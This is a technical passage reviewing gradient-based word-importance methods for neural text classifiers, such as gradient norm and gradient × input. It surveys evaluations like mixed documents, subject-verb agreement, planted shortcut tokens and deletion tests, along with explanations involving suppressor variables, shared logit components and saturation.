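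Some of the agreement between retrained networks may come from the explanation method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared explanations of text classifiers fine-tuned from ten random seeds, partly on artificial data. It found systematic preferences for certain words and positions that random noise couldn't explain. These preferences differed between explanation methods, so at least some of them came from the methods rather than the classifiers.

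### Shared embeddings and the cost of retraining

Gradients from different networks are comparable only if their coordinates correspond. If each retrained network learns its own embeddings from a random start, the seventh coordinate of "poor" in one network has no particular relation to the seventh coordinate in another. We could rotate all of a network's embeddings by a matrix $R$ and rotate its first-layer weights to match. Its output wouldn't change for any text, but every word gradient $g_j$ would become $R g_j$, and its cosine with the gradient in another network could take almost any value. With separate embeddings, even two networks that compute the same function could score about 0.10 on every word.

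The networks therefore need a shared embedding table that stays fixed during retraining. Melamed and Caruana write as if all the networks receive the same embedded text, which suggests a shared table, but they don't say how they arranged this. Gradient × input avoids the problem, because rotating the gradient and the embedding together leaves their dot product unchanged. Rotation also doesn't change the estimated effect of swapping one word for another. Comparing networks by these estimated effects would also exclude any gradient perpendicular to all the embeddings.

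Melamed and Caruana don't give the number of retrained networks either, saying only that the method requires repeating the training "a few extra times". They consider this practical for companies with large datasets and well-tuned training procedures, since the procedure doesn't have to change. After training, each explanation takes one backward pass per network, whereas the version of SHAP that Zafar and colleagues used evaluates the classifier on more than 2,000 edited copies of each text.

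The filter has a more basic problem with classifiers built on a pretrained language model. Pretraining is expensive and developers rarely repeat it, so they would make the retrained copies by fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times. Short fine-tuning barely changes the weights in unused directions. All the copies would then have nearly the same leftover weights, and any off-manifold gradients these produce could agree just as well as on-manifold ones. The filter would need copies pretrained separately, but those would have different embeddings unless the developer fixed the embeddings in advance.

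### Other uses of agreement between networks

Melamed and Caruana presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. No replication or direct follow-up appears to have been published, but several researchers have used agreement between networks in other ways.

One approach is to explain larger units of text. *More Than Words* (2021) compared retrained classifiers by their most important sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP and BERT on IMDB, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53 percent of reviews. Sentences gave more consistent explanations than tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons between retrained classifiers. A sentence usually contains several pieces of evidence, so it can rank as important in two networks that rely on different words in it.

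Networks can also be trained to make their explanations more consistent. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) tested such a method on four copies of a classifier with different starting weights. It measured each word's importance by attention (the weight a transformer gives to each position) scaled by its gradient. The similarity between the copies' top quarters of words by importance was 0.33 to 0.44 after ordinary training and 0.41 to 0.56 with the method, though half of the comparisons with the method were still below 0.5.

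*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a third idea, from 2023, which combines the explanations of many similarly accurate models into a partial order. This order ranks one feature above another only where the models agree, and leaves other pairs unranked. For the film review, it might place "poor" above "the" and leave "poor" and "impossible" unranked. Unlike the filter, it doesn't have to return ten words when the networks agree on only three.

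## Tests of whether the largest gradients fall on the relevant words

Researchers need more than one film review and one PowerShell script to measure how often the gradient norm is largest for the wrong words. They need many texts for which they know what the classifier relied on, and ordinary texts don't come with that information. Some researchers construct or choose texts so that they know in advance where the evidence is. Others remove the top-ranked words from ordinary texts and measure how much the prediction changes.

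### Documents mixed from several texts

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) shuffles the sentences of a test set, joins them ten at a time, and has a trained network classify each mixture. If the network classifies a mixture of reviews as positive, the evidence should mostly be in the sentences from positive reviews. An explanation method therefore scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a text whose true label matches the prediction.

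The experiments used Yelp reviews (positive or negative) and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts on twenty topics. Five networks were trained on each dataset, all starting from the same pretrained 300-dimensional embeddings. The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks. The convolutional network (CNN) applies filters to windows of five words and keeps only each filter's strongest response. The quasi-recurrent QGRU and QLSTM also look at windows of five words, but combine the results in a running summary. The table shows the share of hits for gradients of the logit.

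| Network | Yelp, gradient norm | Yelp, gradient × input | Newsgroups, gradient norm | Newsgroups, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| QGRU | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| QLSTM | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| CNN | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.19–0.22 |

On Yelp, the gradient norm did about as well as a random word, which does well because there are only two labels and the predicted one usually fits most of the sentences. On 20 Newsgroups, the gradient norm beat chance, but only barely for the LSTM, and it was far behind gradient × input for every network except the CNN. In one mixture that a QGRU assigned to Middle East politics, the largest gradient fell on "denominational", in a sentence about religion, even though the mixture also contained the sentence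 "The Armenians just shot and shot."

Poerner and colleagues suspect that the norm does badly because it has no sign. This could account for the Yelp results, because a word from a negative review can strongly affect a positive prediction and still count as a miss. A method that found influential words but ignored the direction of their effect might therefore score no better than chance. The missing sign doesn't easily explain the CNN's result on 20 Newsgroups, where the norm still scored 0.79. The CNN's design may have helped. Each filter passes the gradient back only to the window where it responded most strongly, so a word outside all the selected windows has a gradient of exactly zero.

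Poerner and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, which average a word's gradient over a series of inputs (here 50) between all-zero embeddings and the actual text. For the four recurrent and quasi-recurrent networks on 20 Newsgroups, the norm of the averaged gradient scored 0.21 to 0.58, and its dot product with the embedding scored 0.60 to 0.81. Both ranges are close to those for the ordinary gradient, so in this test the choice between norm and dot product mattered more than the choice between ordinary and averaged gradients.

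On Yelp, the hit rates also depended on which output was differentiated. The networks had a separate logit for each of the two classes, so evidence for "positive" could lower the negative logit instead of raising the positive one. The gradient of the positive logit does not reflect such evidence, but the gradient of the probability does because it depends on both logits. For the CNN, switching from the logit to the probability raised the hit rate of the gradient norm from 0.68 to 0.74 and that of gradient × input from 0.86 to 0.95, but for the GRU, the norm's hit rate fell from 0.61 to 0.57.

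Hits are only a rough measure of faithfulness, since a positive review can contain neutral and even negative sentences. Poerner and colleagues also ranked words by setting one embedding at a time to zero and recording the change in the logit, which measures the effect of removal directly. For the CNN on Yelp, this method scored 0.61, less than picking a word at random. This may be because removing one of several pieces of evidence changes the logit little. Poerner and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute scores but consider comparisons between methods valid.

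Human annotations have a different weakness, because a faithful explanation can be counted as wrong if the network uses words that the annotators did not mark. People had marked the relevant words in about 140 newsgroup posts on medicine and electronics. The word with the largest gradient norm was one of these in 74 percent of posts for the CNN, but in only 7 to 31 percent for the other networks. The annotators had not marked the surname "Kolstad", although 11 of its 13 occurrences in the collection are in electronics posts, so a network could easily learn to use it.

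### Finding the subject of a sentence

Poerner and colleagues ran a second test on unmodified Wikipedia sentences instead of artificial mixtures. They trained networks to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", for example, the verb is plural because "children" is. When the prediction was correct, an explanation method scored a hit if its top-ranked word was the subject.

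Over about 1.4 million sentences, the word with the largest gradient norm was the subject 63 percent of the time for the LSTM, 48 percent for the GRU, 23 percent for the QGRU and 19 percent for the QLSTM. A random word was the subject 27 percent of the time. Choosing the last word before the verb was correct about 66 percent of the time, more often than using the gradient norm for any of the four networks. Gradient × input was correct between 56 and 81 percent of the time, and it beat the last-word rule only for the GRU and the LSTM.

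The subject isn't always the only clue to whether the verb is singular or plural. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" also indicates a plural verb, so a method that ranks "few" first may correctly identify a word the network relied on and still not score a hit. But such sentences are unlikely to explain why the gradient norm did worse than choosing a word at random on the quasi-recurrent networks.

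### Planted shortcuts

In both tests, the researchers assumed which words the network used. Bastings and colleagues instead trained networks to rely on particular words. They invented tokens that never occur in the original data, inserted them into copies of real examples, and labeled the copies by a rule. The copies made each training set 20 percent larger. A network trained on the combined data has to learn the rule for the altered texts and ordinary language for the rest.

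They used three kinds of rule:

- **Single token.** One invented token means label 0, and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that researchers have found in practice. For example, classifiers trained on IMDB learned to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which neither number means much without the other.

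Bastings and colleagues then made two checks on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The network trained on the mixed data had to classify these texts almost perfectly, and every such network scored at least 99.7 percent. A network trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance, and it scored 50 percent. Together, the checks show that the planted tokens were enough to determine the label and that nothing else in those texts could have done so. The researchers also put single tokens from the two-token rules into ordinary examples without changing the labels, to keep the networks from treating any text with an invented token as a special case.

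An explanation method should rank the planted tokens first. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top token, or the top two for a two-token rule. The datasets were SST2 (film-review sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9 percent of them toxic). Each cell below gives the precision for the three datasets in that order.

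| Network and score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |

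For BERT, the gradient norm was nearly perfect at finding the words the model relied on, while gradient × input was poor. The norm matched or outperformed LIME, which scored 0.59 to 1.00 with 3,000 altered copies of each text. Since the words with the largest gradients were the ones BERT relied on, the norm filter would discard those words if their norms exceeded its threshold.

For the LSTM, gradient × input did better than the gradient norm on nearly every task. The norm found single tokens in SST2 and IMDB but only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. On Toxicity, a reader would have had to go down 26 places in the ranking on average to find both tokens of a token-in-context shortcut, and 13 places for an ordered pair. This suggests that one token was usually near the top and the other far below it. Precision was also low for single tokens on Toxicity, but the planted token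 ranked second on average.

The method of reducing the gradient to one score per token also mattered. The L1 and L2 norms gave almost the same results, but averaging the derivatives lowered the precision for BERT to between 0.38 and 0.45. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the average, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13 percent of the time.

They suggest that BERT's residual connections may explain the difference between the two networks. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct route back to the embeddings and may make it less noisy. They did not test this. They also trained only one network for each setting, and retrained copies of a classifier can rank words differently. Still, the BERT result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the norm beat gradient × input by a wide margin in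 all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

However, a planted token is much easier to find than ordinary evidence. It determines the label alone or with one other token, whereas a real review may contain a dozen phrases that each contribute a little.

### Newer transformers

Not all later transformers match the success of BERT, which dates from 2018. Arras and colleagues repeated the subject-verb test in 2025 with about 29,000 sentences and six pretrained language models. They attributed the difference between the logits for the two verb forms to the input tokens, and counted a hit if either of the two top-ranked tokens belonged to the subject. For the gradient norm, they reported the better result from the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm.

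| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

The BERT results agree with those of Bastings and colleagues, although the task is different and has no planted words. For GPT-2, the norm was still well above chance, but gradient × input was not. For Llama, the norm was hardly better than chance, and gradient × input did slightly better than the norm.

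A version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers had a hit rate of about 0.88 for both Llama models, so their predictions did depend on the subject. Residual connections can't be a sufficient explanation, since GPT-2 and Llama have them too. Arras and colleagues could not explain why model families with such similar components gave such different results.

### Deleting words and watching the prediction

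Deletion tests can be run on any classifier, whereas planted shortcuts require a specially trained network and the agreement test works for only one task. The researcher deletes words one at a time in order of rank, starting with the top-ranked word, and records the accuracy or the probability of the original prediction. The faster this value falls, the better the ranking. A common variant keeps only the top-ranked words and checks how close the prediction stays to the original.

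Arras and colleagues ran one of the first such tests for text in 2016, using a CNN for 20 Newsgroups and posts of at least 100 words. They removed a word by setting its embedding to zero. Accuracy on correctly classified posts fell much faster when they first deleted the words with the largest squared gradient norms than when they deleted words at random, and faster still when they ranked words by relevance propagation. Poerner and colleagues report that relevance propagation also beat the norm in a later deletion test on LSTMs. In another test, on a sentiment LSTM, gradient × input tied for first and the L1 norm lagged behind. The norm is at a disadvantage in such tests because it has no sign.

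Feng and colleagues used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word ranked least important for as long as the prediction stays the same. It reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", although one might expect the important words to remain. The model still gave the correct answer from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

This was typical. On average, questions about a passage and questions about an image each shrank to 2.3 words, and the second sentence in a sentence-pair task shrank to 1.5 words. People who answered the shortened questions about passages scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for the originals. People shown a reduced text next to one of equal length made by random deletion had little preference between them.

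Input reduction ranks words by gradient × input, so these results don't test the gradient norm. Errors in the gradients don't explain the results either, since ranking words by removing each one in turn led to the same deletions. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the lowest-ranked word was "Broncos". A person couldn't answer the question without that word, because two teams had practised in different places, but deleting it barely changed the model's answer and confidence. The low rank therefore accurately reflected how little the model relied on the word.

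The experiment also showed a weakness in deletion tests. The one-word question "did" is nothing like the questions the model was trained on, so the model's confidence on it is a poor guide to how it handles real questions. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by training the models further to be unsure about reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, but the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Models with similar accuracy on real text can therefore give quite different results in a deletion test.

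Deletion tests produce inputs unlike the training data, but in a different sense from off-manifold gradients. Each remaining word still has an embedding that the network saw in training, but the network never learned to classify such a combination of words.

Deleting a word can also change how important the remaining words are, and a single ranking of the original text doesn't reflect those changes. In one example, Feng and colleagues deleted the least important word of a question, and "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important.

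### How the result depends on the way of removing words

Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations of seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, against random choices of tokens. They kept the 20 percent of tokens that the explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative ranking should get about 50 percent.

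Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four English datasets, gradient rankings had win rates below 50 percent in 14 when the other tokens were deleted, compared with only 4 for attention rankings. The gradient did especially badly on the short sentences of SST2, where five of the seven models had win rates below 50 percent. For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the gradient in Llama 3.1 picked out "a" and ignored the adjectives, a choice that looked implausible to a person. It also failed the test of faithfulness, losing to every random set on this sentence and three similar ones, both when the remaining words were deleted and when other words replaced them.

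On IMDB's longer reviews, the gradient's win rates under deletion ranged from 43 percent for GPT-2 to 91 percent for Qwen 2.5, with four of the seven models above 68 percent. Longer texts therefore tended to help, although they had slightly reduced the norm's precision for planted tokens in BERT. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that gradients benefit from the context that accumulates over a long text. Keeping 20 percent of a long review also leaves far more words than keeping 20 percent of a sentence.

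Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how words are removed. For Llama 3.2 on a task of classifying how two sentences relate, attention had a win rate of 86 percent and the gradient 84 percent when words were deleted. When words from other examples replaced the removed ones, attention fell to 43 percent, while the gradient barely changed, at 83 percent. In a smaller comparison, using GPT-2 on 100 examples from SST2, the gradient's win rate was 53 percent with deletion but 22 percent when a token for unknown words replaced the removed ones. Such tokens were rare in GPT-2's training, and Basu and Chakraborty regard its output on masked text as degenerate.

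Even the wording of the instruction before the text can change the test's result. With three different wordings of the sentence-pair task, the gradient's win rates for GPT-2 were 15, 24 and 69 percent. GPT-2's accuracy was between 31 and 34 percent with all three, about what guessing among three answers would achieve, so the explanations concern a model that could hardly do the task.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT. On SST2, the words chosen by the gradient preserved the prediction less well than those chosen by LIME, scoring 0.39 against 0.62. On IMDB, the gradient did better, scoring 0.52 against LIME's 0.18. The SST2 result contrasts with the norm's precision of 0.99 for a planted token in the same dataset. A planted token determines the label by itself, while the sentiment of a sentence often depends on several words, so success at finding a planted token may be weak evidence that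 a method can find those words.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* removes words from prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting their embeddings to zero. It scores a ranking of words by the model's average probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked words remain, minus the probability when only those words are missing. On questions about a passage, a plain gradient ranking scored −3.3 points, a random ranking 1.8, and gradient × input 29.2. On IMDB, the three were almost equal, at 0.1, 1.5 and 1.7 points. The paper's own method scored 74.8 on the passage questions and 30.2 on IMDB, so better rankings were possible in both tasks.

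Some researchers mask words at random instead of removing a fixed number. In one such test, each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its importance score, and its embedding otherwise becomes zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that a method with generally higher scores therefore keeps more words. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and a plain gradient kept 21. The random scores also preserved the output better, 0.132 against 0.087, apparently just because they kept more of the text.

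Huang and Chan corrected for this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words. They tested shares from 5 to 95 percent on five datasets, with one Llama and one Mistral model. The plain gradient and gradient × input then performed nearly the same, with averages that never differed by more than 0.004. Both preserved the output better than random scores did. But when the words scored as important were removed, random scores changed the output slightly more than either method for one model, and more than either method on SST2 for both models.

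Huang and Chan found that most of the methods they tested beat random scores only when masking was expected to leave more than half the words in place. They could not tell whether this was because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that their masked texts may still differ from natural ones.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared nine explanation methods for text using ten measures, all of which remove or restore parts of the input. A plain gradient score had an average rank of 5.2 on IMDB and 4.7 on news topics for an LSTM, and 5.9 and 5.8 for a transformer. The gradient therefore ranked near the middle for both models, and the transformer's advantage in the planted-shortcut test did not appear. Occlusion, which scores each word by removing it, ranked higher in all four cases, but tests that also remove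 words favor it.

### What off-manifold gradients would predict

The gradient norm identifies relevant words well in some networks and badly in others, depending more on the network's design than on its age. A network that does well when the text has one strong clue may fail when the clue has two parts, when the evidence is spread over several words, or when the text is much shorter. Results also differ partly because researchers use different methods to reduce the gradient to a score for each word and to remove words. None of the tests split the gradients into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, so they test the off-manifold explanation only indirectly.

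If leftover noise were the main problem, gradient × input should usually do better than the norm, because the norm includes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the embeddings and the dot product excludes it. The results for recurrent networks fit this prediction, and those for Llama fit it more weakly, but some of these results could also be explained by the norm's lack of a sign. For BERT, the norm did better. Off-manifold gradients also can't explain why gradient × input found so few of the planted tokens.

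The differences between networks trained on the same data are also hard to attribute to unused directions. In the mixed-document test, the CNN and the two quasi-recurrent networks started from the same embeddings and used windows of the same length, so their first layers should have had similar unused directions. On 20 Newsgroups, however, the norm scored 0.79 for the CNN and 0.33 and 0.47 for the others. The networks differed mainly in how they combined the windows after the first layer. This difference could still affect how strongly first-layer noise reaches the gradient, but then the unused directions alone would not determine how well the norm works.

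The Llama results are also hard to explain by noise left over from the random starting weights. Long pretraining with weight decay of the usual strength should remove nearly all of those weights. If the Llama models were trained this way, they should have very little leftover noise, yet their gradient norms performed close to chance in the agreement test. Evenly spread noise also would not repeatedly put the largest gradient on the "a" at the start of a film-review sentence, so something would have to make gradients larger at that position.

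BERT could have succeeded even if most of each word's gradient were off-manifold. If the off-manifold part has the same length at every word, it adds the same amount to every squared norm, so the largest gradients still fall on the planted tokens.

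## Other reasons why gradient size and relevance part

Off-manifold gradients explain some of these test results poorly, so there must be other causes too. One is that the norm has no sign. A network may also use a word only to cancel irrelevant variation in another word, or its logits may contain a part that does not affect its predictions. Its response to a decisive word may also have levelled off, which makes that word's gradient too small rather than too large. All of this can happen in directions in which the training data do vary.

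### Words that cancel irrelevant variation

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$. Only $z$ depends on the label, and $n$ is unrelated noise. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, but subtracting it from $x_1$ removes the noise:

$$f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The gradient is (1, −1), so $x_2$ has as large a gradient as $x_1$. The data vary in both directions, so none of this gradient is off-manifold.

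Ratings in film reviews can have this structure. A score of 4 is good out of 5 but poor out of 10. Since log 4 = log(4/5) + log 5, the log of the score is $x_1$, the log of the scale is $x_2$, and the log of the fraction is $z$. If reviewers choose their scale for reasons unrelated to their opinion, the scale alone is no evidence of sentiment. A classifier that computes $z$ still responds equally strongly to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

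Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings, where one channel might pick up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another only the heartbeat. In a second example, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other channel 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

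Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, call the informative part of the data the signal and the part to be cancelled the distractor. They show that in a linear model, the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If $x_2$ picked up only half the noise, the classifier would need to subtract $2x_2$, and the gradient for $x_2$ would be twice as large as the one for $x_1$. If the noise were independent in every direction, the classifier couldn't cancel it, and the best weights would point along the signal. In VGG16, an image network, they found that a direction learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did. They take this as a sign that deep networks do a lot of cancelling.

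Suppressors can have the largest gradient of all in nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, with a label that depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, and the gradient of this product is

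$$(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$$

When $s_1$ and $s_2$ have opposite signs, the last entry is the largest. The suppressor therefore ranks first for every example of one class.

Other explanation methods have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a linear classifier with two inputs and correlated noise, showing that integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Deletion tests, which remove inputs and measure how much worse the model performs, also treat the suppressor as important. In the example above, removing $x_2$ leaves $z + n$, which raises the mean squared error by the variance of $n$. A method would therefore score well on a deletion test for ranking the suppressor highly.

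Gradient × input gives $x_1$ a score of $z + n$ and $x_2$ a score of $-n$. If both are coordinates of the same word's embedding, the dot product adds the two scores and the noise cancels. If they belong to different words, as in the rating, each word's score keeps the noise.

### Is a cancelling word irrelevant?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model might use age to correct for this. A doctor who saw a high score for age could wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. Likewise, a high score for gender might only mean that the model removes gender's influence from other inputs.

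They also point out that the output in such examples can be statistically independent of the suppressor, which makes it doubtful that the model "uses" the suppressor. The output $z$ is independent of $x_2$ across the data because whenever $n$ changes, $x_1$ changes with it. But if someone edits a review to change "out of 10" to "out of 5" and leaves the score alone, the prediction may flip.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates these two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the label. The scale in a rating is relevant if we want to know what a classifier relies on, but not, at least by itself, if we want to know which words are evidence of sentiment in general.

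*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that some features matter only in combination, so testing words one at a time for an association with the label can miss them. Suppose a dataset contains only "good" and "not bad" as positive texts and "bad" and "not good" as negative ones, all equally often. Each of the three words occurs equally often in both classes, so none of them is important by the association criterion, although together they determine every label. It is therefore more accurate to call a suppressor uninformative on its own than irrelevant.

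Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest test on text in *GECOBench*. They wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in gendered words, and trained BERT classifiers to tell the versions apart. They measured what share of each explanation's total importance fell on the altered words. When only words about the subject changed, most methods scored below 0.25. When all gendered words changed, scores were often higher, partly because more words counted as correct.

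The experiment didn't deliberately include suppressors, but some words may have acted as suppressors. The version of the task that alters only the subject leaves "Aunt" in "She touches the heart of her Aunt" unchanged for all three labels. A classifier might use "Aunt" to discount femaleness unrelated to the subject. It might also give the word importance because of gender associations from pretraining, the explanation Wilming and colleagues investigated.

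Two observations would distinguish a suppressor from a leftover off-manifold gradient. Swapping a suppressor for a real alternative changes the logit, whereas an off-manifold gradient has no effect on any swap. Retrained networks should also learn to subtract the same noise, so their gradients at a suppressor should agree. Melamed and Caruana's agreement score would then be high for suppressors and would not filter them out.

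Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013 to replace a linear model's weights with the covariance between each input and the output, to find out whether a feature is informative on its own. In the first example, this covariance is the variance of $z$ for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$. Gjølbye and colleagues adapted the method to nonlinear models by using only data near the input being explained. On artificial images, their version gave fewer false positives than the alternatives. It needs enough training examples similar to the input, which may be hard to find for a long review.

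### Logits that predictions do not determine

A network with several classes has a logit $f_i$ for each class $i$, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit has no effect on the probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{f_c + g}}{\sum_i e^{f_i + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_c}}{e^{g} \sum_i e^{f_i}} = P_c$$

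The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change either. But the gradient of the logit becomes $\nabla f_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function of the text. Two networks can therefore give the same predictions for every input even though their logit gradients rank the words completely differently. Researchers have also deliberately altered gradients without changing predictions.

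The gradient of the probability doesn't have this problem. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive it from the logit gradients:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \left( \nabla f_c - \sum_i P_i \nabla f_i \right)$$

Since the probabilities sum to 1, adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient adds it once to each of the two terms in brackets, so the two copies cancel. Only the difference between a class's gradient and the weighted average over all classes matters.

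In the invented example below, a classifier gives a news story probabilities of 0.6 for sport, 0.3 for politics and 0.1 for science. For simplicity, each word has a single coordinate.

| Word | Derivative of sport logit | Derivative of politics logit | Derivative of science logit | Derivative of sport probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striker | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| reported | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

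The logit gradient ranks "reported" first, although it raises all the logits equally and so has no first-order effect on the prediction.

Such a shared part can arise in ordinary training. Suppose the last layer computes $f_i = v_i \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the layer before it. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to $f_i$ is $P_i - t_i$, where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Summing the derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights gives

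$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = h(x) \sum_i (P_i - t_i) = 0$$

Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the vectors $v_i$ at its random starting value, and this average contributes the same amount to every logit. This resembles the leftover weights in the first layer, except that $h(x)$ responds to real changes in the text, so the resulting gradient can be on-manifold. With $C$ classes, the average has $1/C$ of the variance of a single starting vector, so the effect should be larger when there are few classes. Weight decay would shrink the average here too.

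The part shared by all logits could also reflect something the network has learned. Srinivas and Fleuret note that we can read the logits as a model of how likely each input is under each class, up to a constant. The shared part would then describe how typical the text is in general. A word like "reported" might raise every logit because it makes the text more like news, whatever the topic. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this interpretation on images, not text.

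We can check for this cause by ranking the words again using the probability gradient. If the irrelevant words drop down the list, their large gradients came from the shared part. Off-manifold noise would generally remain, because leftover first-layer weights also affect the differences between logits. For deletion tests, Srinivas and Fleuret similarly recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in the logit.

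None of this applies to a two-class network with a single sigmoid output. Its probability determines its logit, since $f = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$, so adding a function to the logit changes the prediction. The gradients of the logit and the probability also rank the words identically, since they differ only by a factor shared by every word in a text. A two-class network with two separate logits is still affected, because its predictions depend only on the difference between the logits.

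Existing tests suggest the shared part is rarely the main problem. When Poerner and colleagues switched to the probability for their two-logit networks trained on Yelp reviews, the norm's hit rate rose only slightly for the CNN and fell for the GRU. In their 2025 test of Llama, Arras and colleagues explained the difference between two logits, which removes any shared part, and the norm still did little better than chance.

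Gradient × input is ambiguous in a different way, because its scores depend on where the input space has its zero point. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the first layer's biases so that both networks gave identical outputs for the same digit. The gradients were identical too, but gradient × input produced different heatmaps. For text, the relevant zero point is the origin of the embedding space.

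### When a decisive word has a small gradient

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can be close to zero for a word whose removal would change the prediction completely. *HETA* illustrates this with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. At (0, 0), the output and the gradient are both 0, but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1.

The same thing happens when a strong response levels off. Suppose a classifier's logit for "negative" is

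$$f = 4 \tanh(u) + 0.3\,v$$

where "awful" sets $u$ to 3 and "movie" sets $v$ to 1. The function $\tanh$ is almost flat at 3.

| Word | Size of gradient | Gradient × input | Fall in logit if the input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3.98 |
| movie | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both scores rank "movie" first, although removing "awful" has 13 times the effect of removing "movie". "Movie" comes first only because the gradient at "awful" is so small, and nothing is wrong with the gradient at "movie" itself.

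Saturation changes the ranking only if it affects some words more than others. If only the final sigmoid has levelled off, the probability gradients of all the words shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In the example, the response to one word has levelled off inside the network.

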